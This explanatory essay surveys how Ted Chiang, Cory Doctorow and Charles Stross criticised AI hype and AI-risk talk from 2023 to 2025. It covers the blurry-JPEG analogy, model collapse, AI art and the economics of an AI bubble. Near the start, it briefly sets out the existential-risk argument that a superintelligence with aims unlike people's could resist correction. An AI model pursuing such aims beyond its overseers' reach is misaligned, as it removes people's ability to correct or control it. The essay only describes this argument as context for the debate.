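# Science fiction writers as skeptics of AI hype and AI-risk talk, 2023 to 2025

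## Which science fiction writers spoke against AI hype, and what were they answering?

Between 2023 and 2025, the well-known science fiction writers Ted Chiang (American), Cory Doctorow (Canadian) and Charles Stross (British) became public critics of the artificial intelligence industry. In essays, talks and interviews, they argued that companies were overselling programs such as ChatGPT and that the fear of machines wiping out humanity drew attention to the wrong thing. They criticized both the people who sell AI and the people who warn against it, though these groups often see each other as opponents. Here, "AI hype" means anyone's claims about what AI can do, or soon will, that go beyond the evidence, including claims made as warnings.

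### The chatbot and the alarm

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. During training, it calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might follow a stretch of text. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have scored higher. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text fluently. It answers a question by producing a likely next word, adding that word to the text and repeating the calculation. Companies then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, until it responds like an assistant. Because the basic training rewards likely words and does not check facts, a model can also produce fluent but false statements, which engineers call hallucinations. Chiang told TIME in 2023 that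 he preferred "confabulation", because "hallucination" implies a mind that has sensory experiences.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It made generative AI (programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request) a common topic of conversation, and money and publicity followed. A year later, Doctorow (2023) wrote in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* that every billboard on the highway through Silicon Valley advertised an AI company, and that business plans mentioned AI even when the business had none. His rule at his own events was that the first person to mention AI owed everyone else a drink.

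Alarm about AI grew alongside enthusiasm for it. Existential risk from AI is the danger that AI people cannot control could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The argument usually involves superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. If people build one whose aims differ from theirs, they may be unable to correct it. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The statement calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

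The sentence carried weight because of who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were building the most advanced systems. Sympathetic readers could see an unusual admission by people with strong commercial reasons to keep quiet, while suspicious readers could see an advertisement, since saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful.

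Governments took up the subject that autumn at a summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the European Union, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named problems of control as one possible source. It did not mention extinction, and it also covered bias, privacy, fairness and employment. The declaration was therefore much milder than the May statement, although Stross describes the summit as a panic.

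### Chiang, Doctorow and Stross

Chiang studied computer science at university and worked for years as a technical writer. His "Story of Your Life" became the film *Arrival*. His work most relevant to AI is *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a novella about people who raise digital creatures with their own feelings and preferences. He told Julien Crockett in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (2025) that he knew of no physical law against digital beings with subjective experience, but he objects to the suggestion that language models are on the way to becoming such beings.

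Doctorow came to AI from politics, having spent much of his career campaigning on copyright, privacy and monopoly, for many years with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He coined "enshittification" for the way online platforms get worse as their owners pursue profit. His main contribution to the vocabulary of AI is "reverse centaur", his term for a worker who has to serve a machine at the machine's pace, as opposed to a "centaur", whom a machine helps. "I made the tactical error of being sick of talking about AI," he said in Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble*, explaining that he had written a book on why people should stop asking him about it and now had to talk about the book.

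Stross, a pharmacist who retrained in computer science and worked as a programmer at a start-up during the dotcom boom, helped to spread the ideas he now attacks. His novels *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Accelerando* (2005) deal with the singularity, the supposed moment when machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after. *Accelerando* follows three generations of a family as most of the solar system becomes computing hardware. Twenty years after the book came out, Stross told AFP that he had drawn on a mailing list called Extropians, whose members discussed self-improving AI, frozen bodies and space colonies long before investors did. He and Doctorow also co-wrote a comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), named after an old joke about the singularity.

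Their main texts and interviews of these years were:

- 9 February 2023: Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, in the *New Yorker*, likens the chatbot to a copy that has lost detail.
- May 2023: Chiang's *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, in the *New Yorker*, asks whether AI will strengthen owners against workers.
- November 2023: Stross's *We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus*, a talk in Stuttgart, accuses technology billionaires of mistaking old stories for plans.
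- December 2023: Doctorow's *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, in the magazine *Locus*, asks what the boom will leave behind.
- December 2023: Stross's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...*, in Scientific American, puts the Stuttgart argument to a wider public.
- August 2024: Chiang's *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, in the *New Yorker*, locates art in the choices an artist makes.
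- January 2025: Chiang's conversation with Crockett, in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, extends his doubts to machine reasoning and to "the alignment problem".
- December 2025: Doctorow's speech on the reverse centaur, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted, attacks the promise that AI will replace workers; a book followed in 2026.

The three writers were not all answering the same thing. Chiang's first essay appeared about ten weeks after ChatGPT and well before the extinction statement. In it he asked whether a chatbot that paraphrases the web could be preferable to a search engine that quotes it. Doctorow was answering investors. Stross was also answering politicians. He gave his talk within days of the Bletchley summit, after which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Elon Musk on a stage in London. The blog post *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future*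 (2023) reproduced a passage in which Stross complained that the marketing of AI and the fear of it had merged at the summit, and that both came from stories by "popular entertainers like me".

### Why anyone asked novelists

Stross had a case about the vocabulary, at least. Vernor Vinge, who wrote science fiction and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, did more than anyone to popularise the singularity, above all with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He took the mechanism from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human being at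 every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought the physical extinction of the human race was one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening. The thirty years ended in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and before the extinction statement.

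It makes some sense to ask novelists about a public debate whose language comes from novels, but interviewers had other reasons too. Scott Detrow of NPR, the American public radio network, told Chiang that his stories often show an invention upsetting a whole society, and asked whether generative AI was such an invention. Crockett sought Chiang out because a computer scientist, Melanie Mitchell, and a psychologist, Alison Gopnik, had each referred to him when trying to explain AI. (Chiang was surprised to hear this and suggested that the two might be outliers among scientists.) Chiang himself describes a modest role for science fiction writers. In the NPR interview, which Michigan Public carried as *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas*, he spoke of a "vast chasm" between the AI of fiction and the real thing, and said that companies gain by blurring the difference. They would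 like customers to think they are buying the helpful robot butler of the stories. Someone who knows both the stories and the software is well placed to point out the difference.

Stross and Doctorow both reject the role of prophet. Stross has done so since at least 2017, when he told a hackers' congress in Germany, in *Dude you broke the Future*, that science fiction is rarely about predicting anything. In Scientific American he gave a commercial reason. Writers earn a living by recycling what earlier writers did, because readers expect it, and "any foresight is strictly coincidental". Doctorow's reason has more to do with what he thinks the genre is for. In an August 2026 interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, which ChinaTechNews carried as *Cory Doctorow thinks tech executives' story about AI is not an inevitability* (2026), he said that good science fiction asks "who the gadgets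 do things for and who the gadgets do things to". On this view, a novelist may be bad at forecasting and still be a good critic of executives who present one future as inevitable.

Vinge had also thought that his colleagues were losing sight of the future, but for nearly the opposite reason. He wrote that they had run into "an opaque wall" because what lay ahead was beyond human understanding.

The disclaimer also applies to the forecasts these writers make themselves. If science fiction writers have no gift for predicting superintelligence, they have none for ruling it out either. In the same ABC interview, Doctorow called it "just impossible" that a "word-guessing program" would become superintelligent through being taught more words. His standing as a novelist doesn't support that claim, which has to be judged on the reasons he gives and on how the programs turn out.

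### What the profession had at stake

The writers also had a stake in the matter, because language models learn partly from books and the companies had generally not asked the authors. In September 2023 the Authors Guild and a group of novelists, including George R. R. Martin, sued OpenAI for using their work without permission. Two years later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case authors had brought over pirated copies of their books. But Doctorow and Stross had both been involved in the Creative Commons movement, which encourages authors to let others share their work on easy terms, so it would be too simple to treat the three critics as copyright owners defending their property.

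A more immediate shock came from *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction and fantasy magazine that takes submissions from anyone. Its editor, Neil Clarke, wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that spam submissions had been rising since the early days of the pandemic. Fast Company (2023) reported from Clarke's figures that before October 2022 the magazine had banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarised or machine-written work. After the chatbots arrived, it banned 50 in December and just under 120 in January. On 20 February 2023 Clarke stopped taking submissions. By noon that day the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023). Clarke thought none of the available detection software was reliable enough to sort them.

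The machine-written stories that led him to close the magazine to submissions were "not skillfully written", he told Fortune (2023), and had no hope of selling. The people who sent them were mostly trying out a way to make quick money. But bad stories still take up an editor's time, and a chatbot can produce them with almost no effort. This gave people in the trade early, concrete evidence that a program can do damage even when it does the job badly. Chiang later made the same point about the wider economy. He told NPR that generative AI would have "massive repercussions" because companies would adopt it to cut costs, and might destroy whole industries before they noticed how poorly it worked.

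### Three claims to keep apart

Not all science fiction writers agree with Chiang, Doctorow and Stross. Vinge, who won the Hugo Award for best novel three times, took the prospect of extinction seriously thirty years before the technology companies did, and other science fiction writers still take it seriously. The Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder, however, shares Stross's distrust of old stories as guides to the future. Doctorow conceded to the ABC that some colleagues would reject his account of what science fiction is for, adding that "they're wrong". The three also do not always argue the same thing. Their case contains three separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

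One claim is that AI systems do less than their makers say, and Chiang has argued it most carefully. In January 2025 he told Crockett that language models were not a reliable way to get answers and that he saw no good evidence that they would become one. This is the easiest of the claims to check, because people can test whether newer models answer reliably.

Doctorow focuses on the claim that the business is unsound, meaning that investors have put in more money than the products can earn back. The relevant evidence is revenues, costs and share prices. This claim is separate from the claim about the machines. The dotcom crash ruined many investors, but the internet it left behind worked well. A poor product may also make money for a long time if the people who buy it are not the people who have to put up with it.

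The writers give two different arguments for the remaining claim, that the fear of superintelligence is misdirected. Chiang and Doctorow deny that the technology is heading toward superintelligence. Chiang told TIME that a computer that makes itself ever smarter is "a really interesting story idea", and he found it jarring to hear people discuss it as something about to happen. Stross is more concerned with the fear's present effects. He thinks it helps very rich people raise money and steers government decisions on matters such as privacy and face recognition. He could be right about this even if Chiang and Doctorow are wrong about the technology, since a government can neglect current problems to focus on a danger that later proves real.

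## Is a chatbot a compressed copy of the web, and can it make art?

Chiang argues that AI systems do less than their makers claim, mainly in two *New Yorker* essays. The earlier one begins with a photocopier. In 2013 workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave 14.13 for all three. The company called in a computer scientist, David Kriesel. A modern copier scans the page, compresses the image to save space and prints the resulting file. This Xerox machine grouped similar patches of the page, stored one patch from each group and printed it everywhere a patch from that group had appeared. The three area labels were similar enough to be grouped together, so the machine printed the same one in every room.

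This kind of compression is lossy, which means it discards some of the data, so a program can restore only an approximation. Text and software usually use lossless compression, which restores the original exactly, because one wrong character can be disastrous. The JPEG image format is lossy because photographs can do without some detail. The loss in the Xerox copy was a problem because the wrong numbers were crisp, so readers had no visible reason to distrust them.

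### The hundred-to-one copy

Chiang then asks his readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet permanently and want to save all its text on a private server with one per cent of the necessary space. Lossless compression cannot shrink the text that far, so they write a program that finds statistical regularities in it and stores those instead of the words. The program can answer questions with the gist of the text but cannot quote it exactly. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this program. He describes it as a blurry JPEG of the web and says people overlook the blur because the output is grammatical.

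The comparison could explain hallucinations. A program that has discarded ninety-nine per cent of its source has to make up much of what it gives back, and the invented parts will look like the rest, as the room labels did. The comparison also suggests how a chatbot can combine a subject with an unrelated style. Image software estimates a missing pixel by averaging the pixels nearby, a method called interpolation. Chiang thinks ChatGPT does something similar when a user asks for an account of losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, producing text that lies somewhere between the two.

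Chiang discusses at length the objection that a program that compresses text well may have learned something. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter believes that understanding text is the way to compress it furthest, and since 2006 he has offered a prize to anyone who beats the record for lossless compression of a one-gigabyte sample of Wikipedia. The zip format reduces the file to about 300 megabytes, and the record was 115 when Chiang wrote.

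Chiang illustrates the idea with a file of a million sums. Any compression program could save some space, but the best one would probably derive the rules of arithmetic and include a calculator. It could then delete every answer in the file, since it could recover 79,190 from "48,213 + 30,977". It could also do sums that were never in the file. Similarly, a program that encodes the rule that force equals mass times acceleration can leave out many words when it compresses pages about physics.

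Chiang's evidence that language models had not found the calculator came from GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT. GPT-3 nearly always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but its accuracy fell to ten per cent with five-digit numbers. Its mistakes suggested that it was not carrying the 1. A program that adds each column of the sum above without carrying gets 78,180, which has the right number of digits and looks plausible. Many web pages explain carrying, but GPT-3 had learned only to imitate arithmetic.

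Chiang suspected that ChatGPT only imitated an understanding of subjects such as economics, and that it impressed people because it paraphrased. A student who explains a textbook in her own words seems to understand it, whereas one who recites it may only have memorised it. He concluded that lossy compression of text "looks smarter than lossless compression".

### Photocopies of photocopies

Because a JPEG gets worse each time it is resaved, Chiang predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep machine-written text out of the training data for GPT-4. He wrote that his JPEG analogy would no longer apply if models produced text as good as the text they had learned from, but he suspected that this would take a major breakthrough.

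In July 2024 a study in *Nature* seemed to support him. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Much of the damage comes from sampling. If one sentence in 2,000 concerns some rare subject, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor, the chance that none of them mentions the subject is about three in five. The successor then can't learn about that subject, so rare material is lost first. In the simplest mathematical version, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output, variety eventually disappears altogether.

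The researchers tried this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every stretch of the text, trained the next model on the results, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the early generations still wrote about architecture, but the fifth wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages. The models got noticeably worse at predicting real articles when the researchers kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they mixed in a random tenth of it each time.

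That last result pointed to the main reply. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred if synthetic data (training material written by a model) accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of "model collapse", some of which conflict. They objected that many prominent studies unrealistically assume that developers delete all their data after each round. They noted that even in the OPT-125m experiment, the error rose at first and then levelled off. They accepted that rare material is at real risk.

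Two papers from 2026 still differ on when model collapse occurs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* states that collapse is inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* describes a model that learns only from synthetic data and does not collapse, because its sources are stable. The review's claim applies to a closed loop, in which each generation feeds the next, while the other paper allows for a network that includes some stable sources.

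Meanwhile, companies had gone ahead with training on synthetic data. *BeyondWeb* (2025) notes that OpenAI had named it as a key innovation in GPT-5, and describes two common methods of producing it. A large model can write new training material from scratch, or a small one can rephrase existing web pages in a more useful form, such as questions and answers.

Researchers at Meta measured the benefit by training more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on artificial textbooks gave notably worse results on many subjects.

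The Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026), in *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness*, counts all this as a failed prediction. Strictly, Chiang's forecast concerned only GPT-4, and his condition is only half met, since the mixture that worked best at Meta was mostly human writing and the rephrased part was itself based on human writing. But the analogy still fails the test Chiang himself chose, because adding rephrased text helped, whereas adding resaved JPEGs to a collection of originals does not improve it in any proportion.

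### How much the models keep

Chiang also wrote that querying a blurry copy would never return an exact match, but sometimes it does. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost entirely. The models they tested had not memorised most books, however.

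John Morris and colleagues measured storage more directly in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the internal numbers that training adjusts). If that holds for larger models, the Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, can store about 31 gigabytes. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. That is roughly 60 terabytes of text. Compressed as tightly as the Hutter record-holder compressed Wikipedia, it would still fill about seven terabytes, more than 200 times what the model could store.

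A model with so little space can benefit greatly from learning rules, as in the example of the million sums. Morris and colleagues found that once a model's storage is full, it memorises less of each text and starts to generalise. Calling a model compressed may therefore be accurate, but calling it "blurry" is misleading, because a compressed file can hold a method as well as an imperfect copy.

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that models have gone beyond the imitation Chiang found in GPT-3. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After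 several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, again with a Lean proof of the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Neither proof was on the web, so even a perfect copy of the web would not have contained them. Shevlin argues that anyone who relied on the JPEG analogy would have been badly placed to foresee such results.

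Part of Chiang's complaint still holds, because much of the reliability here comes from the proof checker, Lean. It rejects any step that does not follow, so a model can be wrong many times on the way to a correct proof. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check. In *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (2026), an essay for *The Atlantic*, Chiang still maintained that language models would never be as reliable as conventional software, but he now allowed that they might be "good enough" to change how people work in some fields.

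### Ten thousand choices

Chiang's *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024) makes a different argument, which would apply even to a model that never got a fact wrong. He proposes that art results from making a lot of choices. A writer chooses almost every word, so a 10,000-word story contains about 10,000 choices. Someone who types a 100-word prompt has made about 100 choices, and the program has to supply the other 9,900. It can average other writers' choices, which produces bland prose, or imitate one writer, which produces derivative prose.

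Chiang admits that the count is crude, but it supports his point that small decisions matter as much as large ones. He doubts that anyone could replace every sentence of a good thriller with another of the same meaning and still have an entertaining book.

Someone who makes enough choices could still make art with AI, and Chiang mentions one example, the film director Bennett Miller. Miller exhibited twenty images at the Gagosian gallery that he had made with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. He wrote detailed prompts, had the program revise the results repeatedly, and generated more than 100,000 images in all. Chiang is willing to call someone who works with that degree of control an artist. But Miller said he could not get comparable results from later versions, and Chiang suspects that he had been using the product for something it was not meant to do, since OpenAI wants to offer pictures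 that take little effort.

Chiang developed this argument in talks the following year. He told Andrew Erickson, in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), that an artist's tool has to give the artist many things to control, as Photoshop does and a short text prompt does not. He did not object to software as a source of ideas. Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by tossing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, but he still had to write the novel. Chiang was less hopeful about tools for prose. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he said he did not know what a technology for greater control over sentences would look like.

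Chiang's other argument in the 2024 essay is that language requires an intention to communicate. A dog can show that it is happy to see someone, and so can a child too young to speak. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it feels nothing and wants nothing, so on Chiang's view it is not using language. He compares it to a butterfly with wing spots that birds mistake for a predator's eyes. His emphasis on intention is also why originality matters less to him than one might expect. "I'm sorry" is unoriginal, but it is still worth hearing from someone who means it.

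Chiang also doubts that the programs should be called intelligent. He borrows a distinction from the computer scientist François Chollet, who defines skill as how well one performs a task and intelligence as how efficiently one learns new skills. In 2019 researchers taught rats to drive small plastic vehicles by touching copper bars, and the rats were proficient after 24 five-minute sessions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, played 44 million games in training. By Chollet's measure, the rats are more intelligent. The comparison is a little unfair, because AlphaZero started from random play, while the rats already knew how to see, move and look for food.

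### Critics and blind readers

The journalist Matteo Wong thought Chiang had mistaken effort for art. In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), he pointed to a well-known Dada collage whose maker dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they fell, and to Salvador Dalí, who fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. Critics once despised the Impressionists for pictures that took less labour than academic painting. Wong also noted that Chollet's paper allows for many valid definitions of intelligence.

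Wong also thought the argument could hurt the workers Chiang wants to defend. If human work deserves protection because AI output is empty, then the jobs that AI does take over must have been empty too. An illustrator who loses her income to a machine suffers the same harm whether or not the machine's pictures are art.

The literary critic Henry Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed with Chiang that AI was not yet writing good poetry, but he found this mysterious, whereas Chiang attributed it to the technology. Oliver pointed out that people can prompt a model repeatedly, and that writers produce some good pages with hardly any effort. He expected AI to become a new medium, though he could not say whether it would produce a Shakespeare or a *Grand Theft Auto*.

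Chiang can answer some of this. Miller's exhibition meets Chiang's definition of art, so his disagreement with Wong and Oliver is about how many people will put that much work into using the tools, and whether companies will build tools that reward it. The Dada example is harder for him to answer, because the artist made very few choices and the result is still art.

Whether readers like AI writing is a separate question, and the evidence on it has moved against Chiang. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Writers with graduate training in creative writing competed against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some expert and some not, compared the passages in pairs without knowing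 who or what had written them.

When the models worked from prompts alone, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and a lower figure favours the humans. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its writing both for quality (1.87) and, by a wide margin, for closeness to the author's style (8.16).

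This undermines the idea that a model's choices must be dull. But the task was imitation, one of the two things Chiang had already said a program could do, and a 450-word pastiche is little evidence of whether a model can write a coherent novel.

A blind test also hides how a work was made, which Chiang came to regard as essential for viewers to know. He asked Erickson and his colleagues to imagine a machine that produces a deeply moving picture each time someone presses a button. He thinks nobody could respond to every picture with rapture, because knowing that another was always available would make each one seem disposable. On this view, the value of a painting depends partly on what the viewer knows about how it came to exist. He may well be right about people's reactions, but his position is much harder to test because no quality of the work itself could count against it.

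If language requires an intention to communicate, it matters whether a chatbot could have one. Chiang took up that question in a June 2026 *Atlantic* essay. He points out that a model will write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan on request, and nobody supposes that it has brought either man to life. If the characters become "a helpful AI chatbot" and "a user", and a real person types the user's lines, the chatbot is still fictional. No transcript could persuade him otherwise, just as no video could persuade him that an astronaut had reached Alpha Centauri when nobody had yet landed on Mars. He would first want to see artificial creatures, with real or simulated bodies, that could survive as well as a lizard and then cope with new situations as well as a mouse. The best answer came from Rob Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness*.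 He argues that people can dismiss the video because they understand what the journey would take, but nobody understands how experience arises, so nobody knows which steps have to come first. Wiblin adds that an actor playing Caesar does not have Caesar's experiences but does have some of his own, and the same could be true of the program behind the chatbot. He does not claim that today's models are conscious. *Are Chatbots Conscious?*, from the podcast Prosthetic Gods, introduces Shevlin as DeepMind's first in-house philosopher, and he thinks it unlikely that they are. Both men object to Chiang's certainty, and with reason, since his premise that desires and emotions require a body is disputed.

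## Is AI a financial bubble, and whom does the technology serve?

A company cannot indefinitely sell a chatbot for less than it costs to run. In his 2023 *Locus* column, Doctorow assumed that AI was a bubble and asked what would remain after it burst.

The dotcom bubble left behind a lot that was useful. Young people had dropped out of university for jobs that taught them to program, and after the crash they had skills, cheap offices and cheap equipment. In 2001, on a San Francisco pavement, Doctorow met a founder who was selling off his servers for $250 each. The telecoms company WorldCom was a gigantic fraud, but other companies now use its fibre-optic cable. Doctorow thought the energy company Enron, by contrast, left the world worse off. He expected cryptocurrency to leave little more than some bad art and a few programmers who had learned Rust, a secure programming language.

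What remains of AI after the crash depends largely on running costs. A large model uses electricity every time it answers a question, so someone who bought a bankrupt AI company's model and servers for almost nothing would still have to pay for power. Large models can therefore outlive the crash only if customers pay enough to keep them running.

Doctorow sorted the possible customers into three groups. Some have low-stakes uses, such as pictures of their characters in a role-playing game. Others have high-stakes uses and will accept the risk of mistakes. The rest have high-stakes uses and will pay people to check everything, which makes their product better but more expensive. If these customers together pay less than it costs to run the servers, prepare new data and train new models, the business fails.

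He gave no figures for this calculation, but he doubted that the result would be favorable. Low-stakes uses brought in little money, and he could think of no exception. He expected the law to discourage companies from taking risks with high-stakes uses, and he saw an early sign of this in the driverless-car company Cruise, which had just had to take its cars off the streets of San Francisco. For each car, Cruise employed 1.5 supervisors in place of one badly paid driver, and the supervisors were paid more.

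### The price of a second opinion

Doctorow's main example of a high-stakes use is radiology. He mentioned it in the column and developed it in a December 2025 speech at the University of Washington, which he published on his blog, Pluralistic, as *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*.

Suppose a radiologist costs a hospital $1,000 a day and reads 100 X-rays, at $10 each. The hospital buys an AI second opinion for $1 per X-ray. If she reads each image as carefully as before and looks again whenever the AI disagrees, she might manage 98 a day, the figure Doctorow uses. Each X-ray now costs about $10.20 for her time and $1 for the AI. The hospital finds more tumours but pays 12 per cent more per X-ray. To get the cost back to $10, she would have to read 111 a day, spending less time on each.

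The large savings come from dismissing nine radiologists in ten. The one who remains must approve 1,000 readings a day, which gives her about 29 seconds for each instead of nearly five minutes. Her time now costs $1 per X-ray, so the hospital saves $9. In the sales pitch Doctorow imagines, the hospital gives half of that saving to the AI company. The company would collect $4.50 per X-ray instead of $1, so it has good reason to sell the AI as a replacement for radiologists rather than as a second opinion.

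The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the AI being too unreliable to work alone. One *Locus* reader replied that a radiologist with AI might be the best and most expensive option, AI alone the second best and cheapest, and a radiologist alone the worst. If that ranking is right, a hospital could cut costs and find more tumours by replacing its radiologists with AI.

Doctorow answers that the AI is usually right but occasionally makes a catastrophic mistake, and that people cannot stay alert for something that rarely happens. Airport screeners are very good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but they miss the guns and bombs that government testers smuggle through. The hurried radiologist would have the same difficulty, and she would also take the blame for a missed tumour. Doctorow calls a person in her position an "accountability sink", a term he borrows from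 Dan Davies.

### Centaurs, consultants and owners

The radiologist with 29 seconds per image is a reverse centaur. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, published in September, Doctorow (2025) used the idea to explain why some people love working with AI and others hate it. That summer, the publisher Hearst had produced a newspaper supplement that recommended nonexistent books. One freelance writer had produced almost all of its 64 pages, a job that would once have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow thought nobody could have done it without a chatbot, or checked it properly in the time available.

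He contrasted this with his own use of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. He wanted to quote something from a podcast but could not remember which one, so he had Whisper transcribe the last 30 hours of audio he had listened to. He then searched the text and checked the quotation against the recording. He was a centaur because he decided when to use the program and how far to trust it.

His June 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, applies the distinction more widely. The University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped repeats two of its examples. Doctorow likes his car's lane-departure warning because he can turn it off. An Amazon delivery driver has to sign in to at least nine apps and cannot turn off the software that scores their driving.

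Chiang had already linked AI to the power of employers in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023). He compared AI to a management consultancy, which executives can hire to recommend the layoffs they already want and then blame for the decision. According to TIME's summary of the essay, he thought AI would worsen inequality and weaken workers unless the structure of the economy changed. He had made a more general point in 2021, before ChatGPT, when he told the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, as quoted in the kottke.org post *Ted Chiang*.

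He restated the point in October 2026 to the novelist Charlie Jane Anders, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*. He said it is easy to see how AI helps capital against labour, and very hard to see how it could do the opposite. He also endorsed the researcher Ali Alkhatib's suggestion that people think of AI as a political project to centralise power, rather than as a technology that happens to have political effects.

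Doctorow does not go so far. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), he said that it would be weird to oppose statistical inference as such, and that what matters is whom people use it for and against. His afternoon with Whisper shows that a worker can benefit from AI. It does not refute Chiang's claim, which is about power, because Whisper did not give Doctorow any more power to bargain with an editor.

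Doctorow thinks the present kind of AI suits investors particularly well. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he said that earlier programmers built their understanding of a subject into the software, whereas today's companies use enormous amounts of data and computing to find patterns. Money can therefore replace expertise, which appeals to people who have plenty of money and depend on experts.

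### Why investors would pay for it

Doctorow's explanation for the boom starts with share prices. Investors pay more for a company's profits if they expect those profits to grow. He said in the Washington speech that Amazon's shares traded at 36 times its earnings, while the retailer Target's traded at 10 times. If investors began to value Amazon like Target, it would lose 72 per cent of its market value even if its earnings stayed the same. A company that already dominates its market therefore needs a new story about growth, and Doctorow thinks AI is the latest, after cryptocurrency and the metaverse.

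This gives Google, Microsoft and Meta a motive to exaggerate, but it does not show that they are wrong about AI. It also does little to explain OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no older monopoly to protect.

In a September 2025 lecture at Cornell University, which he described in the Pluralistic post *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, Cory Doctorow argued that AI companies have worse finances than early web companies did. Amazon and other web companies lost money at first, he said, but became more profitable with each customer they added. AI companies lose more with each new customer, and each generation of models costs far more than the last. He also objected to circular deals, saying that Microsoft "invested" in OpenAI by giving it credit to use Microsoft's servers, then counted the credit as revenue when OpenAI used it.

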